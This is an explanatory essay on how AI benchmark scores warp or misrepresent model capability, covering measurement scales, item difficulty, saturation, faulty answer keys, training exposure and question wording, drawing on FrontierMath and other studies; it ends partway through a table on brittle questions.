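# How far AI benchmark scores distort capability, and whether the distortion can be undone

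## Scores, scales and what a benchmark is meant to measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each task or question is an *item*, and the marks combine into a *score*, usually the percentage of items a model got right. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has about 16,000 items, but most people see only a model's average across all of them. Results on individual items are often unavailable, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses averages to put many benchmarks on one common scale.

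People care about a score on those 16,000 questions mainly because of what it suggests about an ability in the world, such as skill at mathematics or software engineering. That ability is the benchmark's *target capability*. So people plot scores by date, look for bends in the curve, and conclude that AI progress is speeding up or stalling. Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argued in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most such conclusions are unfounded, because they rest on arithmetic with numbers whose units nobody has checked.

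Vaintrob pictures models as points on a line of capability, which a benchmark maps onto a scale from 0 to 100. The mapping stretches some parts of the line, so that a small gain in capability produces a big jump in score, and compresses others. This *warping* keeps models in order but changes the spacing between them. Vaintrob grants that there may be no single line of capability, since one system can have excellent logic and a poor memory and another the reverse, but thinks the picture still works for a particular ability.

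FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics problems that most people would find very hard. A model that moves from 30% to 50% has solved 60 more of them. A new training method may have made it much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems may all have required one skill that earlier models lacked and the new model picked up. The score is the same either way, so someone has to go through the problems to find out which happened.

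Vaintrob's answer to how warped real benchmarks are was "I don't know". The essay offers only an impression, which Vaintrob calls weak, that different benchmarks do not jump or flatten at the same times. They presumably would if they all measured the same thing without distortion.

### Order, intervals and ratios

The vocabulary for this problem is older than AI. In the 1930s, a British scientific committee spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure a human sensation such as loudness, and its members still disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry.

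An *ordinal scale* gives only order. Geologists rank minerals from 1 to 10 on the Mohs scale of hardness, but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 8 to 9. Squaring all the numbers would lose no information, because the order would stay the same. On an *interval scale*, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. Converting to Fahrenheit keeps the two steps equal (50 to 68 and 68 to 86), but squaring the numbers would make them unequal.

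However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is only a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, which is no longer a doubling. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, they are about 333 and 303, so the higher temperature is roughly 10% greater. Kelvin is a *ratio scale*, which means an interval scale with a true zero.

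Each of the usual questions about AI progress asks for one of these scales.

| Question | What it compares | Scale it needs | Changes to the numbers that leave the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is model A better than model B? | Positions | Ordinal | Any that keep the order |
| Is progress speeding up? | Gaps between successive models | Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant |
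| Is A twice as capable as B? | Distances from zero | Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant |

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 20%, 40% and 70%. Progress appears to speed up on a linear axis, where the gains are 20 and then 30 points, but to slow down on a logarithmic axis, because the score first doubles and then rises by only 75%. Both axes rank the models in the same order, so the ranking alone gives no reason to prefer either axis.

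Companies also make claims about ratios, which are shakier still. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement of February 2026 reported a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar logic puzzles, and called this "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro", the previous model. The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities* gives the earlier score as 31.1%, so correct answers rose by a factor of 2.5. It would be equally fair to say that failures fell by a factor of 3, or that the odds of solving a puzzle rose more than sevenfold. All three figures are correct for ARC-AGI-2, but turning any of them into a multiple of *reasoning* would require knowing what zero reasoning is, and a score of zero on a hard test does not show that a model has none.

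The example also resolves an apparent disagreement over what kind of scale a score is on. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classifies leaderboard rankings as ordinal and reserves ratio scales for quantities like training time and energy use. Yet a percentage of correct answers has a true zero, and 20% is twice 10%, so the score is on a ratio scale when it is treated as a count of items passed. It may be only ordinal as a measure of the target capability.

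Statisticians have long complained about Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to software that used it to guide the choice of analysis. Stevens himself allowed that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results. But the claim of acceleration in the example above still fails, because the conclusion reverses when the axis changes.

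### Two steps from a score to a capability

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, split the inference from score to capability into two steps, first from the score to whatever the test measures, and then from there to what people care about. If Alice gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and Bob gets 4, the first step is to work out whether Alice would also beat Bob on a much longer test of the same sort. The second is to work out whether being good at that sort of question is the same as being good at maths.

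Ordinary statistics can deal with much of the first step. A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly scores 86%, and if those questions are a random draw from a large pool, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. Four times as many questions would halve it. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published a statistical framework that distinguishes accuracy on the fixed list of questions from accuracy across what ExecutiveGov's summary calls "a broader population of similar questions".

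Adding questions to a benchmark does not ensure that it measures the intended ability. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a coding benchmark whose items came from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change when the benchmark is run again, but the top models are the ones whose training data included the site. The benchmark therefore precisely measures memory for particular solutions. It lacks what psychologists call *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures.

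Sometimes a test measures a quantity accurately, and that quantity closely tracks the ability of interest. Lewis observes that someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is, give or take some quibbles, half as fast as a professional sprinter. In football, a stopwatch still measures running speed on a ratio scale, and faster players are better, other things being equal, but nobody thinks a great footballer runs ten times as fast as an ordinary professional, or that 5% more speed makes a player 5% better.

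Claims about the order of models can be fairly reliable even when both steps are quite imprecise. If each step has a correlation of 0.9 and their errors are independent, the end-to-end correlation is 0.81. If scores and capabilities also both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the more capable one about 80% of the time. With correlations of 0.6 in each step, the figure drops to about 62%, which is poor but still better than chance.

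Lewis makes the stronger claim that order is preserved as long as the correlations are above zero. That claim depends on the assumption about slippage. If the models that do better on a test than their general question-answering skill warrants also have less real ability than that skill suggests, the errors in the two steps compound. With a correlation of 0.6 at each step, the overall correlation could then be zero or even negative, while with 0.9 it could not fall below 0.62.

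A gap in scores reflects the size of a gap in capability only if each step from capability to score is close to linear, and even a perfect rank correlation does not guarantee that. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a worker who marks five AI-written summaries of legal cases from 1 to 9, where 7 means usable without edits. The worker gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an automated grader gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The grader's order and intervals match the worker's, but each of its marks is four points lower, so three summaries are usable by the worker's marks and none by the grader's.

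The data come from 33 set-ups in which a language model graded AI answers to workplace tasks, and from ratings by workers experienced in the relevant occupations. All 33 set-ups ranked the answers better than chance. The workers rated 61.1% of answers acceptable, while the graders' shares ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. One grader's ratings averaged only 0.12 points higher than the workers', but it overstated the acceptable share by 17.3 percentage points because its ratings clustered near the threshold.

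The study is about graders rather than benchmarks, and even the best of the near-complete set-ups agreed with the workers on only 65.8% of pairs, compared with 64.3% for a crude model based on word frequencies. The general point does not depend on those numbers, because Lyu and Thompson also prove it in a few lines. Multiplying the scores within each task by a positive number and adding a constant, with both chosen separately for each task, preserves every ranking within a task but can give the task averages any values. A scale with a fixed top and bottom limits this but does not prevent it.

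Some researchers already work within these limits. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks by how they rank models rather than by their scores. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can construct benchmarks, checks the ranking of models separately from the level and spread of their scores, because a new benchmark can rank models correctly and still give scores that are too high, too low or too close together.

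Lewis does allow a little more than ordering, since people can often rank gaps that are very unequal. For example, they can tell without a unit of democracy that the gap in how democratic the United States and North Korea are is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland. But they would struggle to compare the gap between China and Turkey with the gap between Turkey and Norway. Most disputes about the pace of AI concern gaps that are similarly hard to compare.

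### Warping, noise and errors that favour particular models

A score can mislead in other ways than by warping, and the remedies differ. It helps to write the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as a sum:

score(*m*, *b*) = *f*<sub>b</sub>(capability of *m*) + *u*(*m*, *b*) + *e*(*m*, *b*)

Here *f*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's *response curve*, which gives the expected score at each level of capability. The term *u* is this model's advantage or handicap on this benchmark for reasons unrelated to the target capability, and *e* is luck.

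Luck, the random noise *e*, averages out as the model is retested or items are added. Warping, the bend in *f*<sub>b</sub>, remains however often the test is repeated, because more items of the same mix only measure the same curve more precisely. Warping affects all models in the same way, so two equally capable models have the same expected score. As long as the curve rises, more capable models have higher expected scores. Vaintrob mentions that a benchmark could be so badly made that scores fall as capability grows, but thinks designers are much better at avoiding this than at avoiding warping.

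The term *u* is more harmful because it can put a weaker model above a stronger one. For example, a language model may tend to choose option A, or may do poorly with a particular question format. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter stresses that such effects persist as a test gets longer, because the same quirk affects many items. Psychometricians use the term *differential item functioning* for cases where an item is easier for one family of models than for another of equal ability.

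The study of 56 benchmarks seems to have found a case where the distortion changed how models ranked. It compared its results with those of HELM, an established evaluation project. On four benchmarks that depend on the exact format of the answer, the two sets of model scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the study's did not. The figure is rough because only three models appeared in both sets, but a change of scale could not have produced it, since stretching an axis doesn't change the order of the models.

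If warping were the only distortion, one correction curve per benchmark would fix every model's score. No such curve exists for *u*, which can only be removed separately for each model, if at all.

Physicists once faced a similar distortion in measuring temperature. Stevens describes how equal degrees on a thermometer are marked off by equal volumes of expansion, but mercury and alcohol expand slightly unevenly and slightly out of step with each other, so thermometers made with the two liquids disagree. Over a long time, physicists used better instruments and better theory to correct each other, and eventually produced a scale they could trust. Lewis doubts that AI is in as good a position, since its measures disagree far more than thermometers ever did and there are few fixed points like freezing and boiling to check them against.

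The size of the distortion in benchmark scores is still unknown. A typical benchmark's response curve might be straight enough over its middle range that a 10-point gain means much the same anywhere in that range, or it might bend so much that the apparent trend is mostly an effect of the test. It is also unknown whether anyone can undo the distortion by working out the curve and using it to convert scores back into capability. Nobody can observe capability directly, so any method has to estimate the curve and the models' capabilities together from the scores. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, does this for human examinations.

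## How the choice of tasks stretches and compresses the scale

A benchmark's response curve depends mostly on how hard its items are. If a model passes every item up to its own capability θ and fails every harder one, its score is *F*(θ), the share of items with difficulty θ or less. The slope of the curve at θ is then the density of items at that difficulty. The same gain in capability therefore adds more points where many items are close in difficulty than where items are sparse.

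Suppose difficulty runs from level 1 to level 10, and the best model rises one level a year. Two benchmarks have 100 items each. The even one has 10 at every level. The lumpy one has 30 at each of levels 5 and 6, and only 5 at each of the others.

| Year (and level of the model) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the even benchmark (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
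| Score on the lumpy benchmark (%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

The lumpy scores rise slowly for four years, rise quickly for two and then level off, although the model improved at the same rate throughout.

Real models are less consistent than the one in the example. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but together they solved eight different ones. Such inconsistency makes the response curve smoother, but not straight. If the model in the example passes everything below its level, 75% of items at its level and 25% of items one level up, its biggest yearly gain on the lumpy benchmark falls from 30 points to about 24, and the period of fast gains lasts four years instead of two.

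If we know each item's difficulty on an independent scale, we can convert scores back into the model's level. On the lumpy benchmark, 50% means level 5 and 80% means level 6. Without that knowledge, we can't rule out another history that would give exactly the same scores in every year. In that history, the items are evenly spread, and the model gained half a level a year for four years, three levels a year for the next two, and half a level a year after that.

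Benchmark tasks are probably seldom spread evenly across levels of difficulty. Tasks that every current model passes, or every current model fails, don't help distinguish the models, so designers have a reason to write tasks near the limit of what current models can do. Combining two collections can also leave too few tasks at the difficulties between them, which is a concern where the short and long tasks meet in the suite from METR, an AI evaluation group.

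### Human difficulty as an independent scale

The obvious candidate for an independent scale is how hard people find each item. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, has labels of this kind. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. After Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in June 2026, the benchmark had 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

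Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If the tier labels ranked problems by difficulty for AI as they do for people, models should do clearly worse on Tier 4.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Epoch normally scores models on 41 Tier 4 problems, excluding the two public ones, so a score of 88% has a standard error of about 5 points. Fable 5 also scored near the top of both scales, where a difference in difficulty would have little effect on the scores. Models with lower scores did do worse on Tier 4. On the uncorrected version, GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4, going by the figures in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Within Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) found that models had solved a larger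 share of the problems in the lower tiers.

So the labels do rank problems by difficulty to some extent, at least between whole tiers. They are less reliable for single problems, because a model may not use the method the author had in mind. According to Epoch AI, no model had solved one Tier 4 problem until GPT-5.4 Pro did, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known the preprint existed.

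The format may add to the mismatch. FrontierMath answers must be checkable by computer, and many are whole numbers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* draws on experience helping to select problems for contests with numerical answers, and reports that it is "surprisingly hard to make creative math problems in this format". Such a problem may be hard for people because it needs obscure knowledge or a long calculation, but neither necessarily makes it much harder for a model.

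Even if the tiers ranked problems perfectly by difficulty, their labels would not show how much harder Tier 4 is than Tier 3. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and by June Fable 5 had scored 88%. That rise may reflect an enormous gain in mathematical ability, or a more modest gain that was enough to solve many problems of similar difficulty for AI.

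### All-or-nothing marking

The marking rule can bend the curve too. FrontierMath gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, so nine good steps and one slip earn as much as a blank page. If a problem needs *k* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability *p*<sup>k</sup>. For ten steps the results are:

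| Reliability per step | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the whole problem | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

On a ten-step task, raising a model's reliability per step from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to its score, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds about 56. At the low end, a model can appear to have no ability. Epoch AI uses the same formula to calculate that a model with 50% reliability per step would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving a ten-step problem at least once. Real curves are probably less steep, because steps are not independent and a model can notice and fix its mistakes.

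This effect was central to a dispute over "emergent" abilities. In 2022, researchers reported that some skills, such as arithmetic with long numbers, appeared suddenly once language models reached a certain size. Critics replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the answers were marked. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump often became a steady rise.

Whether the bend is a distortion depends on which capability the score is meant to measure. An employer who needs ten-step jobs finished without a mistake should care about the 35% success rate on whole jobs, not the 90% success rate on each step. But the 35% would mislead a researcher who wants to know how fast single-step reliability is improving.

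### Floors and ceilings

The response curve is flat at both ends of the scale. Models too weak for the easiest item all get the same low score, and models that can pass the hardest all get the same high one. When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of it, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Because those models all scored near zero, the benchmark could hardly rank them.

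Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice tests, most of all for weak models. With four options, a model that can solve a share *s* of the questions and guesses on the rest can expect to score *s* + (1 − *s*)/4. A model that can solve none therefore averages 25%, and one that can solve half averages 62.5%. Calculating *s* from the score removes the average effect of guessing but not the effect of luck. On a 100-item test, a model that can solve four questions can expect 28 points, three more than a model that can solve none, but luck typically moves either score by about four points. FrontierMath largely avoids this problem because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions that a model is very unlikely to guess.

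The ceiling is nominally 100%, though errors in the answer key can lower it. The response curve flattens near the ceiling, and converting an error in the score into an error in capability means dividing by the curve's slope. Small score errors there therefore become large capability errors, even when the analyst knows the curve exactly.

Suppose the lumpy benchmark's 100 items are a random draw from a large pool with the same mix. At level 5, the score has a standard error of 5 points and rises 30 points per level, so the standard error of the capability estimate is about a sixth of a level. At level 7, the score's standard error falls to 3.6 points, but the score rises only 5 points per level, so the capability estimate's standard error is about 0.7 of a level. For a model beyond level 10, the score puts no upper limit on the capability estimate.

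By September 2026, Tier 4 was in that position. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, equivalent to 40 of 41 problems, and AI models had between them solved every problem at least once. On FrontierMath Erdős, a newer set that asks for formal proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, henry reports that Astra solved 2 of 68. These scores place Astra's ability between the levels of difficulty the two benchmarks test, but they don't show how far apart those levels are.

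### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, many taken from the reports that AI companies publish with their models. They call a benchmark *saturated* when noise hides any differences between the top models and their scores are close to the highest achievable in practice. If noise hides the differences but the scores are not close to that limit, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and scores may separate again as models improve.

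To put a number on this, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result *R*, the saturation index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers label high or very high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

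The index does not quite match the definition, because it uses the best observed score in place of a separate measure of the ceiling. Five models that all scored about 30% would therefore get a high index value, even though much higher scores were still possible. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart in practice.

The count of 29 also depends heavily on how the researchers treated noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of items with its square root, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. If the top model on such a test scores 95% and the fifth scores 94%, the saturation index is 0.91, which is very high. With all 10,000 items in the formula, it would be below 0.0001, which is very low. When the researchers used full item counts across their whole sample, only 18% of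 benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, but the ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed, with a correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

The share of benchmarks with a high saturation index rose from 43% among those released in the previous two years to 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. It also didn't matter whether models chose from a list or wrote their own answers. Benchmarks put together by experts seemed less saturated than others of similar age.

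### Capability signals in transcripts

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether full transcripts of how models reached their answers can distinguish between models when benchmark scores no longer do. The researchers, from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and several other groups, recreated saturation from past data. They grouped models into half-year periods and used the seven or eight models from one period as references for the eight models from the next. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all got it right.

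For the saturated items, the researchers kept only transcripts that ended in a correct answer, so that correctness could not reveal which models were stronger. They used item response theory to estimate each new model's capability from the harder items, then tried to predict that estimate from the transcripts they had kept.

In the method that worked best, a language model compared two correct transcripts for the same item and judged which came from the more capable model. It compared each pair twice, with the order swapped. The researchers used comparisons between reference models, whose capabilities they had already estimated, to convert the strength of a preference into a gap in capability. The predictions therefore reproduce the existing scale's spacing, including any distortion in it.

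Across 16 new models and four domains, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26. A baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the reference models had an error of 1.37, about five times as large. The eight coding models from early 2026 range from about 0.9 to 1.9 on the capability scale, and the method's typical error for that group was about a third of a unit.

The fivefold figure probably overstates how good the method is. The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores progress, and new models are usually better than those of the previous half-year. The main comparison doesn't include a forecast that simply assumes the trend will continue. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between domains, the researchers estimated the method's error at 42% of the baseline's, with a 95% credible interval from 20% to 93%. In the main analysis, the improvement was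 statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

It is also unclear what the judge bases its choices on. Hiding the models' reasoning made the error three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. Hiding their tool use quadrupled the error in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding. In one physics example, the judge preferred the stronger model for writing out a derivation, but overlooked a mistake in it.

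A judge that relies on such habits can fail when the habits change. In early 2025 companies released many reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical capability of the study's five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, against 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the extra length explained only part of it. The method did better with six closed models released later, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding, it beat the baseline on all six, even with their reasoning hidden.

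## How faulty questions, training exposure and test conditions shift scores

An uneven mix of question difficulties bends the response curve in the same way for every model, but faulty questions, training exposure and test conditions can favour particular models. The term *u* in the score equation includes these model-specific effects, and a difference of a few points in *u* is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

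### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

Some benchmark faults lower scores without changing how models rank. If the answer key is wrong for 10 of 100 questions, almost no model will match it on those ten, and the highest achievable score drops to about 90. A model that can solve 90% of the questions then scores about 81, and one that can solve 85% scores about 77. The gap shrinks slightly, but the ranking stays the same. Ambiguous questions can reverse the ranking. If the ten questions are ambiguous instead, and the weaker model happens to read them all as the author did while the stronger model never does, the weaker model scores 85 and the stronger one still scores 81.

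FrontierMath seems to have had mostly the first kind of fault. Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A thorough human review followed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the version released on 12 June corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Errors were about as common in the hardest problems (38% of Tier 4) as in the rest (43% of Tiers 1–3).

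Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left rankings broadly similar. This is the expected result if most of the errors were incorrect reference answers that no model could match. But if one model took the old version and its successor took the new one, part of the difference between their scores comes from the corrections and will look like progress when scores are plotted over time.

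Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to do this kind of review on a much larger scale. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, read the instructions, tests and reference answers of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. In 25.7% of tasks, it found at least one major issue, meaning one it judged to make the task unsolvable. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety, where a language model often grades the answers.

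Many of these faults reward habits rather than ability. In one example, the task is to sort records, but the test accepts only descending order by a second column that the instructions don't mention. In another, the test compares a program's output with a stored text that ends in a line break, so of two equally good agents, only the one that habitually prints the line break passes.

The researchers checked the auditor's findings against faults that other people had found independently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests AI agents on command-line work, had proposed repairs for 21 issues, and the auditor found 14 of them. On three benchmarks with lists of known faults, between 41% and 58% of its findings strictly matched a listed fault. These figures probably understate its accuracy, because such lists are incomplete. When people reviewed seven tasks that the Terminal-Bench maintainers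 had left alone, they confirmed 8 of the auditor's 11 findings on those tasks.

False alarms and missed faults partly cancel out in the total. On those three benchmarks, the auditor reported 79 findings compared with 57 known faults, so the real share of broken tasks may be closer to a fifth than a quarter.

Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some model rankings. Some of the rise may be spurious, because dropping any group of tasks that models mostly fail will raise the average. If many of the flags are wrong, the filter has also removed hard but valid tasks.

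Even carefully built benchmarks can contain errors. *Every Benchmark is Broken* notes that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each Terminal-Bench 2 task, yet the maintainers later repaired 22 tasks. The same essay describes an error that raises scores instead of lowering them. Olympiad medallists built a coding benchmark whose public test cases let some incorrect solutions pass, which presumably helps models that write plausible but wrong code the most.

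OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified from its evaluations partly because the tests may reject correct solutions, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* agrees with OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified but disagrees with the choice of replacement.

Reviewers can find suspect questions with less effort by looking at which models answer them correctly. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question, so a question with the reverse pattern is worth checking. Stanford AI Lab used statistics on response patterns to choose questions for expert review in nine widely used benchmarks, with a language model doing a first pass. Up to 84% of the questions at the top of its lists were flawed. Such methods will struggle to detect a wrong answer key when every model is marked wrong, because the question then looks like a very hard one.

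People choosing a benchmark have had no single place to look up such faults. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which audits benchmarks and labels them as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge.

### Exposure to test items

Benchmark questions often end up in the text used to train language models, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Exposure depends on what text each developer collected and when. A test published in 2021 had no time to spread into the training data of a model from that year, but a 2026 model may have trained on copies posted over five years. Differences in exposure can therefore change how models rank, and the resulting score gains can be mistaken for improved capability.

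The most direct way to measure the effect of training exposure is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see how far each model's score falls. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, by writing about 1,200 new ones. Scores fell by up to 8 percentage points, though many of the leading models lost little or nothing. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems, which suggests they had seen them before. The method depends on the new questions being no harder than the old ones, and it works only until the new ones also end up in training data.

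Benchmark designers keep questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but any benefit would go only to its own models. One check would be to compare how OpenAI's models score on the problems the company can see and on those it can't, using rival models' scores to control for differences in difficulty.

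### Training on the kind of task tested

Fresh questions can't reveal that a developer trained a model on thousands of exercises in the style of a test without using any of its questions, because that practice raises the model's score on old and new questions alike. Whether this counts as a distortion depends on the target capability. Practice at school arithmetic does improve school arithmetic, but if people read the score as a sign of general reasoning, it will overstate how well the model reasons.

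Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called this practice "training on the test task". In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), they proposed giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. When they did this, newer models lost much of their apparent advantage over older ones that had used similar amounts of computing power. The remedy requires training each model further, which outsiders often can't do with the leading closed models.

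*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for exposure, task training and selective reporting together, using only published scores. If developers tune their models for the benchmarks they report, those models should look more capable on reported benchmarks than on others. The study counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had ever published a score on it. Reported benchmarks tend to be older and easier, so the study compared only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, nine reported and ten unreported.

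The researchers then estimated each model's capability twice, once from each set. Two scales built from different benchmarks have no common zero, so one benchmark had to appear in both sets as a reference point. The researchers repeated the comparison using each benchmark as the reference and averaged the results. Models came out 0.12 capability units higher on the reported set, about a fifth of a year's progress at the study's overall rate of 0.55 units a year. The researchers call it a sixth, which fits the faster rate of about 0.69 they estimate for the period after April 2024.

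To test whether the gap could be luck, they repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the gap between the two halves. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the reference benchmark, and averaged 0.22. Random splits fairly often produced gaps at least as large as the original, so the result is not statistically significant.

This result does not show that developers avoid tuning for benchmarks. The average p-value roughly indicates the test's precision. If gaps from random splits follow a bell curve around zero, their standard deviation is roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in both directions or only one. The true inflation could then be anywhere from somewhat below zero to 0.3 or 0.4 units, or seven to nine months of progress at the upper end. The data therefore make a full year of inflation unlikely but are compatible with half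 a year or none.

The labels are also crude. A developer can train on the kind of task in a benchmark without publishing a score on it, which would make the measured gap too small. But the unreported benchmarks include GeoBench and a test of physics in pictures, and developers may have neglected such skills, which would produce a gap without any tuning for tests. Inflation that affects both sets equally would not show up in the gap.

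The average gain across all models can't show whether tuning changed their ranking. The ten best models in the study lie within about 0.2 units of one another. If each had gained exactly 0.12 units from tuning, the ranking would stand. If one developer's models had gained 0.24 units and another's nothing, the average would be the same, but the ranking at the top could be wrong.

### The wording of questions

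A benchmark normally asks each question in one wording, and a model that answers it correctly may fail a paraphrase. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not treat this as random error. They write a model's result on an item as a sum:

result on item = ability on item + *s*(wording) + *r*(settings) + *g*(context) + luck

The functions *s*, *r* and *g* are systematic shifts that together make up part of *u*. Jo and Wilson think the effects of wording are unlikely to cancel out over hundreds of questions, because the questions usually all come from the same people or the same procedure and so share stylistic habits.

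When researchers tried about 20 rewordings per question on eight tasks with seven small open models, scores on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 percentage points. In a task about rhymes, the original wording lowered a small Llama model's score relative to that average and raised a Qwen model's. In a task about causation, the original wording ranked the smaller of two Qwen models above the larger one, and did the same with two Gemma models. Averaging over rewordings put the larger model first in both pairs, as one would expect. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the deviations were mostly smaller, about 0 to 8 points on one of the two tasks.

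In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define a question's *accessibility* for a model as the share of its equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. A question is *reliable* if the model answers every tested wording correctly, *brittle* if it answers only some correctly, and *absent* if it answers none correctly. The model's accessibility profile is the distribution of accessibility across a benchmark's questions.

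The researchers had a language model write the paraphrases and other models check that the meaning was the same. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 97–98% of the pairs they examined. Each question had at least five wordings, and each benchmark had 18 to 21 models, none of which wrote out long reasoning before answering. For the median model, these were the shares of brittle questions:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Brittle questions |
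|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 55% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 37% |
| GSM8K, MATH-500, BFCL | Mathematics and use of software tools | 20–24% |
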